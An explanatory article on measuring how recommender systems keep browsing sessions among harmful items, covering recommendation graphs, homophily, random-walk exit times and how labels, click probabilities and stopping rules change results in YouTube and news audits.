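# Measuring how recommender systems trap browsing sessions in harmful content: random walks, homophily and expected time before exit

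## What it means for a browsing session to be trapped

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a very large collection to show a particular person. One common type suggests what to view next alongside the current item. YouTube's "Up Next" panel, for example, shows a short ranked list of videos while another plays. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube wrote that recommendations of all kinds account for more viewing than search or channel subscriptions.

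Because every item carries such a list, a person who keeps clicking follows a chain of items that nobody planned as a whole. Researchers represent these recommendations as a recommendation graph, a network whose nodes are content items and whose directed links run from each item to the ones recommended beside it. A session, meaning the sequence of items one person consumes in one visit, is then a path through the graph. If harmful items link mostly to one another, a path that enters this group may take a long time to leave. A session is "trapped" only in the sense that it is slow to leave. The person can still close the tab, search for something else, or click the one link in the list that leads elsewhere.

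### How a site fills the list

Two videos can count as related because the same people watch them or because they are about the same thing. *Up Next* (Bendersky, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues, 2014) describes both methods as Google engineers used them at the time. The co-viewing method links two videos if people often watch them in the same session. It needs no information about what the videos contain, so it can find connections that sorting by topic would miss. YouTube's own example is a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos like jazz. The method works poorly for new or obscure videos because few people have watched them.

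The content method describes each video by a set of weighted topics, drawn from sources such as its description, common search queries and playlist names, and looks for videos whose topics overlap. A trailer for the zombie film *World War Z* has the topic "horror movie", so the method can link it to trailers for other horror films even if nobody has watched them together. In a live experiment on YouTube traffic, Bendersky and colleagues found that combining the two methods worked better than co-viewing alone, especially for new videos.

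Recommender systems have changed a good deal since 2014, but they still use both kinds of similarity. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, in production at YouTube, that selects candidate videos for later ranking by generating short codes that represent them. The codes come from the content of each video, and training pushes videos that people often watch together towards similar codes. According to *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a large model at YouTube predicts how a user would respond to an item (for instance, the chance of a click, a save or a dismissal), and a decision policy uses those predictions to choose what the user sees. The main signal for the list beside a video is the video now playing.

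Someone measuring the graph from outside can usually reduce all this to one number for each pair of items. *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each pair a relevance score between 0 and 1 for how likely a person who has just watched the first item is to be interested in the second. The site lists the few items with the highest scores, in order.

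A list built this way is likely to show homophily, the tendency of links to join items of the same kind. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word in 1954 for the likeness between friends. Homophily can arise without anyone intending it, because the most relevant video to show beside one about sourdough is another about sourdough. The same is true of videos claiming the moon landing was faked.

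The strength of this tendency has to be measured for each site. *MythTriage* (2025), an audit of YouTube videos about opioid addiction, followed recommendations through five levels. At the first level, 12.7% of the recommendations beside myth-supporting videos led to other myth-supporting videos, compared with 5.4% of those beside myth-opposing videos. By the fifth level, the figures were 22.2% and 3.3%. Meanwhile, the share of myth-supporting videos among all recommendations fell from 4.9% to 0.3%. The audit therefore found clear homophily, but most recommendations beside myth-supporting videos still led out of that group. If every myth-supporting video had the average fifth-level list, a viewer clicking at random would leave the group after about 1.3 clicks on average. This average can hide a few tight clusters in which a viewer would stay longer.

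### A walk through three videos

Suppose a site has only three videos. A and B both promote a fake cancer cure, and C is about baking bread. The site recommends B first and C second beside A, and A first and C second beside B. A viewer starts on A and takes the first recommendation 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time.

The viewer's path is a random walk that moves from each item to a recommended one with fixed probabilities. The probability that the viewer is still on a fake-cure video is 0.8 after one click, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after two, and 0.33 after five. After ten clicks, about one viewer in nine has not left the fake-cure videos. Each click has a one-in-five chance of leading out, so the viewer takes five clicks on average to leave. Fabbri and colleagues call this average the segregation score of the starting item.

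The calculation is this simple because it assumes the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the current state (here, the video on the screen) and not on the earlier steps. A viewer on a tenth fake-cure video therefore has the same 20% chance of clicking through to C as a viewer on the first. This simplifies how people behave, since real viewers get bored or become more interested as they watch. It also simplifies how YouTube works, since its panel mixes videos related to the current one with others that the system selects for that viewer based on their history, which includes how they reached the current video.

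A and B are called transient states because the walk eventually leaves them for good, while C, the harmless one, is called an absorbing state because the walk never leaves it in the model. A real viewer might click from C's list straight back to A, but the analyst ignores C's outgoing links because the aim is to time the first exit. Measuring the total harm a viewer meets in a whole visit would require including those links.

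### From the random surfer to YouTube

The idea of modeling a user who clicks links at random is older than video recommendation. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the founders of Google, explained their method for ranking web pages with a "random surfer" who keeps following links, eventually gets bored, and starts again on a random page. Pages that the surfer visits often rank highly. With two colleagues, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, they also noticed that two pages linking only to each other would trap the surfer and accumulate rank without limit. They treated this as a defect in the ranking formula and fixed it with the jump to a random page. Ten years later Google researchers ran random walks over YouTube's viewing data, but they did so to find videos to recommend, not to evaluate recommendations.

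In a 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society, Rebecca Lewis mapped a network of political YouTubers who appeared on one another's channels and connected mainstream audiences to the far right. In 2019, Kevin Roose wrote in the *New York Times* about a young man who had spent years in that world. *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways (Extended Abstract)* (2023), a short version of the paper by Fabbri and colleagues, cites both works as background to its central concern, that recommendations may lead users towards radical content they never set out to find. Neither Lewis nor Roose measured how many clicks it takes to leave such content. Fabbri and colleagues did, using a random walk on a graph with harmful items marked.

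In 2019, YouTube began to demote what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. The company reports a 70% fall in US watch time on such content when it was recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It also cites published papers that found no steering towards extremes. YouTube produced the 70% figure itself, using its own definition of borderline content. Even if the figure is accurate, watch time can fall because fewer people reach borderline videos or because those who do leave sooner, and the time before exit measures only the second effect.

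### Sessions and feedback loops

Public debate mostly uses looser terms. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) traces their origins. Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011, and people have used "rabbit hole" for online wandering since at least the mid-1990s. Pariser defined his term as "the personal universe of information that you live in online" in an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011). The term now usually means that personalised selection narrows what a user sees.

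In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 empirical studies and found that the term "filter bubble" was used for three different phenomena: one in what the algorithm exposes people to, one in the narrowing of users' behaviour, and one in the reinforcement of their preferences. This may help explain why findings conflict. *Filter bubble*, a 2019 review in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, found little evidence that such bubbles exist and noted that users of search and social media appear, if anything, to see more varied content than non-users.

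*Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a stricter definition by Lien Michiels and colleagues, in which a filter bubble is a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. The three-video example doesn't meet this definition, because neither the recommendation lists nor the viewer changes during the session. Even a logged-out, first-time visitor with no history could spend ten clicks on A and B.

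Change over time needs a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour shapes later recommendations. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which users respond to recommendations, their responses become new data, the data update the model, and the updated model recommends something different. In co-viewing, for example, listing video B beside video A leads more people to watch both, which raises the count of shared viewers that put B there. Bendersky and colleagues called this a "rich get richer" effect. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) treats a related problem, selection bias in user feedback, as something a working ranking system has to correct for.

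A person can be caught in a session without a loop narrowing what they are offered, or the reverse. For instance, someone might leave the fake-cure videos after one click every time and still find, a month later, that the homepage offers little else. The remedies also differ. Changing a link beside A helps the next visitor at once, but a loop may undo the change when the model is next trained on what people watched.

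The two also run on different timescales, though the separation is not clean. Zhang and colleagues report that each of their models trains on a window of several weeks of data, far longer than anyone's visit, so it is reasonable to treat the model as fixed during a session. But its inputs can change. The YouTube system that He and colleagues describe takes in the user's watch history and real-time context, so the recommendation lists can shift from one click to the next while the model stays the same. A graph with fixed links is therefore an approximation even for a single evening, and a better one where the recommendations depend mostly on the current item.

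Fabbri and colleagues write of "radicalization pathways", and a footnote in their paper defines radicalization as a change in beliefs, feelings and behaviours, but their model contains only items, links and clicks, so it does not measure belief. Stray and colleagues describe the feedback loop as running between what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and they argue that evidence about exposure does not settle whether anyone's thinking has changed. They note that studies of media effects tend to find small effects on average, with room for larger ones in a few people or over long periods. A long stay among harmful videos may still matter in itself if the videos are distressing or give dangerous medical advice.

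### The question and four choices behind any answer

The remaining question is how long a user on a harmful item must follow recommendations before they lead out of harmful content. The answer depends on the labels, the links, the click probabilities and the stopping rule, and the three videos show how much each can matter.

Exit times depend on which items someone has labelled harmful. In their YouTube data, Fabbri and colleagues put "alt-right", "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web" videos into one harmful class because earlier researchers had found that their audiences and content overlapped. Counting the "intellectual dark web" videos as neutral instead could not lengthen the exit times and would probably shorten them. In the small example, relabelling B as neutral cuts the wait from A to exactly one click. In a plain-language summary of the work, Fabbri (2022) concedes that a two-way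 label is a strong assumption and suggests scores between 0 and 1 instead.

The links depend on what the researcher could record. Suppose the researcher recorded only the top recommendation beside each video. If video A's top recommendation is B and B's is A, a walk that reaches either one never leaves the pair, which is the same loop that caught the random surfer. A short-video feed such as TikTok's, the subject of a European Commission finding in 2026, has no list beside each video, so the links have to come from another source.

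Click probabilities are often based on a guess about how far down a list people look. If a viewer of A or B were equally likely to click either recommendation, the average number of clicks before exit would drop from five to two, with no change to the site.

The stopping rule determines when the count ends. So far the count has ended only at C, which assumes that viewers never leave the site before then. Suppose instead that before each click there is a 10% chance that the viewer closes the site. The average number of fake-cure videos watched falls from 5 to about 3.6 even though the recommendations are the same, because about 36% of sessions now end before reaching C.

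## Building the recommendation graph and measuring homophily

A researcher has to settle the graph's links and labels before applying click probabilities and stopping rules. Outsiders rarely have a site's own record of the lists it showed, but they can save the recommendations it displays, rebuild the lists from data on movements between items, or link items with similar text. Some of the homophily in the finished graph may come from the method used to get the links rather than from the site.

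### Saving what the site displays

In a crawl, a program opens one page after another and saves the recommendations on each. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) did this between May and July 2019 for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. Their data cover 349 channels, 330,925 videos and about 2.5 million video recommendations. Of the channels, 84 belong to the alt-right, part of the white supremacist movement, and 112 to the alt-lite, whose members entertain similar ideas but disown white supremacy. Another 85 belong to the "intellectual dark web", a loose circle of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The other 68 are media channels, included for comparison.

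The team started from published lists of prominent figures, added channels from keyword searches, and then twice followed links from those channels to related ones. This method biases the sample towards channels that link to each other. The team repeated the video crawl 19 times, connecting through seven locations in four countries, and visited the channels in random order so that one visit would not influence the next. They never logged in, so the recommendations do not reflect any account's history.

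They then merged all the rounds into a graph with one node per channel, weighting each link by how often the recommendation appeared. Any recommendation of something outside the data leads to a single extra node called "Other". Channel recommendations are the related channels that YouTube listed on a channel's own page. The percentages below come from the published version of the paper, Horta Ribeiro (2020).

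| Type of recommendation | From | To intellectual dark web | To alt-lite | To alt-right | To media | To "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Intellectual dark web | 19.03 | 1.57 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 76.35 |
| Video | Alt-lite | 2.46 | 12.70 | 0.13 | 3.24 | 81.47 |
| Video | Alt-right | 1.89 | 1.15 | 8.55 | 3.38 | 85.03 |
| Video | Media | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0 | 14.84 | 84.77 |
| Channel | Intellectual dark web | 52.78 | 22.88 | 0 | 3.12 | 21.23 |
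| Channel | Alt-lite | 13.69 | 55.15 | 3.38 | 2.82 | 24.96 |
| Channel | Media | 4.94 | 4.36 | 0 | 28.78 | 61.92 |

The row for channel recommendations from the alt-right is missing here because its printed figures, which include 25.73 twice, add up to 116.83%. If the other three entries are right, one of the two should be 8.90, but the paper doesn't show which.

Alt-lite channels sent 55% of their channel recommendations to the alt-lite but only 13% of their video recommendations. Viewers see the video recommendations while watching, so these are the more natural basis for modelling a session, but more than three quarters of them lead to items that nobody labelled. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore trusted their simulated walks on the channel graph more.

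A crawl is useful because it records recommendations that YouTube actually displayed, though only to a logged-out program in mid-2019. Merging videos into channels makes the graph less realistic, because it adds routes that no viewer had. If one video on a channel recommends a cookery programme and another does not, a walk on the merged graph that arrives at either video can leave for the cookery programme.

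### Rebuilding the lists by matrix factorisation

Crawled recommendation lists are incomplete, and matrix factorisation fills the gaps with estimates. It starts from a table with a row and a column for every video, in which each cell counts the moves from the row's video to the column's. Most cells are empty. The method gives each video two short lists of numbers, one for when it is the starting point and one for when it is the destination. It chooses the numbers so that multiplying a starting list by a destination list, number by number, and adding the results roughly reproduces the count for that pair. A common procedure, alternating least squares, holds one set of lists fixed while it solves for the other, then swaps them, and repeats until the numbers barely change. The same calculation then produces a score for each pair whose cell was empty.

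Ideally the counts would come from viewing data. Fabbri and colleagues instead fed in the 2019 crawl, treating each saved recommendation as if a user had followed it. They used the results as relevance scores and gave each video a list of the 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring others. Their graphs are therefore estimates of YouTube's recommendation lists based on a sample of those lists, and contain no information about what anyone watched.

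The estimate adds links that the crawler did not record. Suppose the crawler recorded links from video P to X and Y, and from video Q to X, Y and Z. The method gives P and Q similar numbers, so Z scores well for P and may enter P's list. The estimate also seems to remove the exits to "Other", since the nodes come from the videos in the dataset. Clicks that left the tracked channels in the crawl then have to land inside them in the rebuilt graph.

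Fabbri and colleagues also dropped videos with few views. A minimum of 10,000 views left 105,143 videos, 43% of them harmful, and a minimum of 100,000 views left 31,524 videos, 48% of them harmful. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, followed much the same procedure with the same minimums and got 150,572 and 40,415 videos. They used a later version of the data and could not tell exactly which version Fabbri and colleagues had used, so the two papers' numerical results are not directly comparable.

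### Linking articles by their text

Both teams also built graphs of news articles without using any data on user behaviour. The articles come from NELA-GT, a collection of English-language news with reliability ratings for the outlets. A language model turns each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Coupette and colleagues measured the similarity of two articles by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. The articles most similar to a given one become its recommendations.

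Fabbri and colleagues built one graph for each of the four months with the most articles. Each graph had 22,296 to 28,861 articles and ten recommendations per article. Coupette and colleagues built one graph from all 93,455 usable articles from January 2021, and smaller ones from the articles that matched keywords for COVID-19 or for the events of January 6.

These lists are best read as what a recommender would produce from the articles' text alone. No website ever displayed them. They connect articles from hundreds of outlets as if one site carried them all, and they ignore popularity, which a real news feed would probably take into account.

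### Measuring homophily

Homophily is a matter of comparison with chance. For each harmful item, add up the click probability that it passes to harmful items, and average the result over all harmful items. Call this average H. Then work out E, the share that would reach harmful items if links ignored labels. The simplest choice for E is the harmful share of all the items that a link could lead to. The index

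(H − E) / (1 − E)

is 0 when links ignore labels and 1 when harmful items link only to each other.

In the earlier example of two fake-cure videos and one about bread, 80% of the clicks from each fake-cure video go to the other, so H is 0.8. Each could link to one harmful and one neutral video, so E is 0.5 and the index is 0.6. The homophily on that site comes entirely from the order of the recommendation list. Each fake-cure video links once to a harmful video and once to a neutral one, so counting links instead of clicks would give an index of 0.

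The choice of E can determine whether the index shows homophily. In the 2019 crawl, excluding "Other", the three communities send between 77% and 87% of their video recommendations to themselves or one another. About 81% of the tracked channels belong to these communities, so a comparison by channels shows almost no homophily. A comparison by videos is better because the recommendations lead to videos. In the data that Fabbri and colleagues used, only 43% of the videos with at least 10,000 views were harmful, and using that figure for E gives an index between about 0.6 and 0.8. The 43% is only approximate here because it applies to a filtered set.

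Comparing harmful sources with neutral ones avoids the problem, because if links were independent of labels, both would link to harmful channels at the same rate. Media channels sent 0.39% of their video recommendations to the three communities, while the communities sent 12% to 21% of theirs there, at least thirty times the share. Leaving out "Other" changes the figures to 2.6% and 77% to 87%, but the ratio is still about thirty. The crawl is therefore good evidence of homophily among the labelled channels, though the actual level is very uncertain.

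If a few harmful videos appear in thousands of recommendation lists, harmful and harmless items alike will often link to harmful content. This popularity can look like homophily if E is based on a simple count of items. Setting E to the share of all items' click probability that goes to harmful ones corrects for this.

H is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the worst places to start. Suppose half the harmful items send 99% of their clicks to each other, and the other half send only 21% to each other, with all remaining clicks going to neutral items. H is 0.6, but a viewer who starts in the first half needs 100 clicks on average to leave, while one who starts in the second needs about 1.3. If every harmful item sent 60% of its clicks to other harmful items, H would be the same, but viewers would need 2.5 clicks on average wherever they started.

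### Why recommenders link like with like

Collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on other people's behaviour, produces homophily because audiences overlap. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that in 2018, about half of the people who commented on alt-right channels also commented on the alt-lite and the intellectual dark web. Each of these people adds to the counts that link the communities. Matrix factorisation then extends these links, because it gives similar numbers to videos that share some neighbours, which leads them to share more.

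These audiences overlap with others. By one measure of shared commenters, the alt-lite and the intellectual dark web overlapped with media channels about as much as with the alt-right. But when a site recommends only the few highest-scoring videos, a small difference in relevance can exclude neutral videos entirely. Suppose a harmful video has a relevance score of 0.6 with each of a hundred other harmful videos and 0.5 with each of a hundred neutral ones. About 55% of its recommendations would be harmful if the site chose them in proportion to their scores, but all of them would be harmful if it showed only the top five.

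Matching items by content also groups similar items together, even without audience data. Items that promote the same claim use the same names and phrases, so the language model gives them similar numbers, and the short list again keeps only the closest matches. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Derek O'Callaghan and others simulated a recommender that used only channels' descriptive data and found that it grouped extreme-right topics together.

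Text is a weaker guide to harm than audience in one respect. An article claiming that a vaccine causes infertility and an article refuting it share most of their vocabulary, so a text-based recommender may well link them. Few people may read both, in which case a recommender based on behaviour would keep them apart. Text-based graphs should therefore be more mixed, and the news graphs are.

### How the YouTube and news graphs differ

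Coupette and colleagues counted the links between categories of channel or outlet and found that harmful and harmless items were much more interwoven in the news graphs than in the YouTube graphs. The news graphs also spread links more evenly across items, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0% when every item receives the same number of links to nearly 100% when one item receives them all. Fabbri and colleagues found a coefficient of at least 90% for harmful videos in the YouTube graphs. In the news graphs, it was at most 50%.

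A few harmful videos appear in a very large number of lists, whereas no article dominates to that extent. Coupette and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the links, because the YouTube links derive from interactions and the article links from cosine similarity. This seems right, although the "interactions" were crawled recommendations. The difference also partly explains why changing a few links has a much larger effect on the YouTube graphs.

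Relevance scores are also more uneven on YouTube than among news articles. The best matches among news articles have scores similar to the next best, so a slightly different language model might well produce a different list.

Harmful items are more common in the news graphs that Fabbri and colleagues built, at 61% to 65%, than in the YouTube graphs, but the worst starting points are usually easier to leave. The highest segregation score of any item ranges from 30 to 335 clicks in the news graphs and from 328 to 719 in the YouTube graphs. If links ignored labels, a walk in either kind of graph would take two or three clicks on average to leave harmful content. Even one neutral link in a list of five gives a viewer a real chance to leave, so a score in the hundreds requires a cluster where almost every list is entirely harmful.

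The figure of 719 is specific to a graph with ten estimated links per video, so it is not a fact about YouTube itself. The figure rises from about 590 with five links to 719 with ten, then falls to about 330 with twenty. The news graphs also vary widely, from 30 for September to 335 for October. One tight group of nearly identical articles could account for a jump of that size.

### What the labels change

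Two of the researchers behind the 2019 crawl labelled most of the channels, after watching at least five minutes of each. They assigned each channel to one of the three communities or to none. They agreed on 75.57% of the channels (95% confidence interval 67.5% to 82.5%) and discussed the rest until they reached a decision. Fabbri and colleagues put "alt-lite" and "alt-right" in a single harmful class, which removes disputes between those two labels, so agreement must be at least as high. The disputes that still matter are those between "harmful" and "none", and we can't tell from the overall figure how many there were.

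The results clearly depend on which communities count as harmful. With "Other" left out and all three communities counted as harmful, 83% of video recommendations from alt-lite channels and 77% of those from alt-right channels lead to harmful channels. If the intellectual dark web counts as neutral, these figures fall to 69% and 65%, and the average number of clicks before exit falls from between 4 and 8 to about 3. If only the alt-right counts as harmful, its figure falls to 57% and the average number of clicks to 2.3.

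#### Binary or graded

Coupette and colleagues replaced the two-way label with a cost between 0 and 1, and tried two graded versions. Both give the alt-right 1 and the alt-lite 0.8. One gives the intellectual dark web 0.6 and channels for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, 0.4. The other reverses their order, with 0.2 for the intellectual dark web and 0.6 for incel channels. Grading avoids drawing one sharp line but requires many smaller judgements of this kind.

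Time before exit still needs a cutoff to determine when a walk has left harmful content. Coupette and colleagues used cutoffs of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 to compare their method with one that accepts only binary labels. Under the first set of costs, a cutoff of 1.0 counts only the alt-right as harmful. A cutoff of 0.6 adds the alt-lite and the intellectual dark web, and a cutoff of 0.4 also adds two antifeminist groups. Homophily can be measured from graded labels without a cutoff, by comparing the average difference in cost across a link, weighted by click probability, with the average difference between items paired at random.

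In their artificial graphs, the choice between binary and graded costs mattered much only when links depended on cost. In one set, each item linked to five others at random, and the choice made almost no difference to the harm met along a walk. In the other set, an item was more likely to link to items with a similar cost. With binary costs, this rule forbids any link between harmful and harmless items, so the graph splits in two. With graded costs, the graph stayed connected, though the walks still varied two to three times as much as in the random graphs. Binary labels can therefore exaggerate separation when a researcher uses them both to generate the links and to measure them.

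#### Item or channel

In both the YouTube and the news data, each item takes the label of its channel or outlet. This saves labeling work, since 349 decisions cover 330,925 videos, but it means that every link between two videos on the same channel connects items with the same label. Measured homophily therefore rises if the site tends to recommend more videos from the channel being watched.

Errors can also shorten the measured time before exit. The Golden One, an alt-right channel in the data, began with videos mostly about exercise and video games. Those videos carry the harmful label too, and they have this effect if they link to ordinary fitness videos. An unreliable news outlet's report on a football match has the same effect. This may partly explain why harmful and harmless articles look so mixed in the news graphs.

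#### Items without a label

How a researcher treats "Other" has the largest effect. The table below shows the share of video recommendations that stay in harmful content, counting all three communities as harmful, under three treatments of the unlabelled items. The last row gives the range of average clicks before exit, assuming that every video in a community has that community's average recommendation list.

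| From | "Other" is neutral | "Other" left out | "Other" is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual dark web | 20.6% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Alt-lite | 15.3% | 82.5% | 96.8% |
| Alt-right | 11.6% | 77.4% | 96.6% |
| Average clicks before exit | 1.1–1.3 | 4.4–7.8 | 30–33 |

The last column is only an outer limit, because it treats everything outside the 349 channels as harmful. It also assumes that unlabelled items have recommendation lists like those of the communities. The true figure is probably much nearer the first column, since most of YouTube is not political. But the researchers could not have found every channel of these kinds, so some "Other" items must come from channels they missed. Labelling a random sample of a few hundred "Other" items would narrow the range more than any improvement to the model of clicking.

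Newer data can avoid some of these problems. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) presents two datasets with warnings for individual items. The researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier recommendation data with such labels. One dataset combines film ratings from the recommendation service MovieLens with votes from Does the Dog Die?, a website where users report whether a film contains, for example, gore or an animal's death. It covers 32,604 films and 137 warnings. The other covers 306,111 stories from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, with 36 types of warning drawn from user-written tags and a record of which users liked which stories.

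A warning applies to a film if at least 75% of the votes are yes, and does not apply if at least 75% are no. About 79% of the possible pairs of film and warning have no votes. Among pairs with a clear result, 17% carry the warning. Treating every pair without a clear yes as safe lowers the figure to 3.5%. Neither figure is likely to be right, because people probably vote more often on films where the warning might apply.

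Neither dataset records which items a site displayed beside which, so researchers have to rebuild the recommendation graph from the ratings or likes. Kovacs and colleagues trained standard recommenders on both datasets and compared the share of items with a given warning in each user's top 100 recommendations with the share in that user's history. On both datasets, the personalised algorithm lowered that share on average and gave lower figures than recommending at random or by popularity. This is compatible with strong homophily, because the measure compares recommendations only with the user's own history. If half the films in a user's history have a gore warning and 40% of their recommendations do, the measure shows a reduction, even though 40% is about twice the share among all the films.

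## Modelling the session as a random walk

A finished recommendation graph shows where a viewer could go next, but not how often viewers take each link, where they begin or when they stop. The researcher has to supply all three to simulate sessions on the graph, and each choice can change the measured time before exit severalfold.

### Which link the viewer takes

The simplest assumption is that viewers are equally likely to click each link in a list. A more realistic one is that they are more likely to click links near the top, for instance with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a list of three. Coupette and colleagues ran their experiments under both assumptions.

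Suppose every harmful video on a site has three recommendations, two harmful and one neutral. The table shows the average number of clicks before exit for each position of the neutral link. In the last column, autoplay starts the top recommendation in 60% of moves. In the other 40%, the viewer chooses the first, second or third recommendation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

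| Position of the neutral link | Equal probabilities | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | With autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Second | 3 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 12.5 |

If every link is equally likely to be followed, moving all the neutral links to the bottom of the list doesn't change the result. Autoplay makes the order matter much more, because it raises the top link's probability to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and cuts the third link's to 0.08. If autoplay made every move, two harmful videos at the top of each other's lists would alternate until the viewer intervened.

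A researcher with click logs can estimate the probabilities instead. The standard estimate divides the clicks on a link by all clicks from that page. *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network* (Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson, 2026) gives the example of an article on ice cream whose links to chocolate, strawberry and vanilla received 12, 8 and 4 clicks. The estimates are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

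Links that nobody clicked make the time before exit hard to estimate. Suppose the two harmful links beside a video received 12 and 8 clicks and the neutral link received none. The standard estimate gives the neutral link a probability of zero, so if every harmful video has links like these, the walk never leaves the harmful videos. Bertics and colleagues avoid zeros by adding 0.1 imaginary clicks to every link, which gives the neutral link a probability of 1 in 203. Adding one whole click would make it 1 in 23. The average time before exit is then 203 clicks or 23, depending on a constant unrelated to the site.

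Privacy rules can create the same problem. Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of how often readers clicked each link, but leaves out links with ten or fewer clicks. Arora, Gerlach and colleagues (2022), in *Wikipedia Reader Navigation*, tested the effect of this omission by training models on simulated walks, then having them rank the possible next articles in real reading sequences. The score averages one divided by the rank of the article the reader chose, so a perfect model scores 1. In English, the score was 0.325 with walks based on the full counts and 0.316 with walks based on the public counts. In Persian, where there is less data, it fell from 0.361 to 0.270.

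Walks that treated all links as equally likely led to a score of only 0.017 in English. This is strong evidence against assuming equal probabilities on Wikipedia, where an English article has about 36 links on average. The assumption should cause less error on a list of five or ten recommendations, which the site has already selected for relevance.

### Where the session starts

Coupette and colleagues started walks from every item and gave each the same weight. This is reasonable for studying the graph as a whole, but real sessions start more often from some items than others. *Agents, Bookmarks and Clicks* (2010) makes this criticism of the random surfer model behind Google's ranking, and its simulated users start from their own bookmarks instead.

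In the earlier example, half of the harmful videos take 100 clicks on average to leave and the other half take 1.3, so the average over all harmful videos is about 51 clicks. If 90% of the sessions that begin on harmful videos begin in the half that is easy to leave, the average over sessions is about 11 clicks. If 90% of them instead come from a forum that links to the half that is hard to leave, the average is about 90.

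Weighting starting items by popularity is a common compromise, since views and subscriber counts are public. But a video's view count includes views from people who reached it through recommendations in the middle of a session. Search engines and outside links can also send many people to a video on a channel with few subscribers. The right weight is the number of sessions that begin on each item, which usually only the site can count. Arora and colleagues had access to Wikipedia's server logs, so they could start each simulated walk on the first article of a real one.

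### When the session ends

A researcher can run every walk for a fixed number of steps, which is easy to simulate and explain. Another option is to cap the count, so that it stops at the first exit or at the cap, whichever comes first. *RePBublik* (Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues, 2021) uses a cap in its "bubble radius", a measure of how long readers take to reach a page with the opposite opinion, and suggests setting the cap from records of real visits. A cap prevents a few extreme items from dominating an average, but it also hides how extreme they are. With a cap of ten clicks, a cluster that takes 100 clicks on average to leave scores 9.6, and one that takes 1,000 scores just under 10.

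The third option is a constant chance of stopping after each item. Coupette and colleagues used 5%, 10% and 20%, which give average sessions of 20, 10 and 5 items. With a 10% chance of stopping, the three click probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 is the chance that the session ends. Session lengths vary widely around the average of 10 items, with half of the sessions ending within seven items and about 12% lasting for more than 20.

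Two rules for ending a session can give different results even when the average session length is the same. Suppose a viewer starts on a harmful video and has a 20% chance of leaving harmful content with each click. If every session lasts exactly five items, the viewer watches an average of 3.4 harmful videos before the first exit. If the viewer instead has a 20% chance of stopping after each item, the average session is still five items, but the average number of harmful videos falls to 2.8.

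Real sessions do not seem to have a constant chance of stopping. Arora and colleagues studied English Wikipedia sequences of at least two pages and found that 75% had exactly two, while 0.5% had ten or more. If readers had a constant 75% chance of stopping from the second page on, only about 0.0015% of sequences would reach ten pages. Some readers may be much more persistent than others, or people may become less likely to stop the longer they browse. Either way, a model with a constant chance of stopping, set to match typical sessions, will predict far too few long sessions, where a viewer could spend a lot of time in a harmful cluster.

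The chance of stopping may also depend on the item. Coupette and colleagues use one value for all items, although their equations allow it to vary. If harmful videos hold people's attention better than others, a single value will understate how many of them people watch. Autoplay probably lowers the chance of stopping, since a viewer who does nothing gets another video.

### The simulated walks on YouTube

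Horta Ribeiro and colleagues combined these choices in the walks they ran on their 2019 crawl. Each walk began on a channel chosen from one community with probability proportional to its subscriber count, then took up to five steps along the weighted links. They ran 10,000 walks for each of the four starting groups.

At each step *k*, they recorded the share of walks that were on a channel from a given community and the share that had visited such a channel at least once. The second share can only rise as the walk goes on. Suppose each click has a 10% chance of landing on a harmful item, regardless of what came before. At step five, 10% of walks are on a harmful item, but 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, have landed on one at least once. If walks never left harmful items once they arrived, both figures would be 41%. A small gap between the two is therefore a sign of trapping, while the second figure alone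 shows only how easily walks reach harmful items.

| Start | Community reached within five steps | Channel recommendations | Video recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite | Alt-right | about 4% | about 0.05% |
| Intellectual dark web | Alt-right | 1.5% | not stated |
| Intellectual dark web | Alt-lite | 25% | about 7% |
| Media | Intellectual dark web | 2.5% | about 4.5% |
| Media | Alt-lite | just under 1% | about 1.5% |

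The walks can follow indirect routes that a count of direct links misses. No intellectual dark web channel in the crawl recommended an alt-right channel, so the 1.5% of walks that went from one to the other had to pass through the alt-lite.

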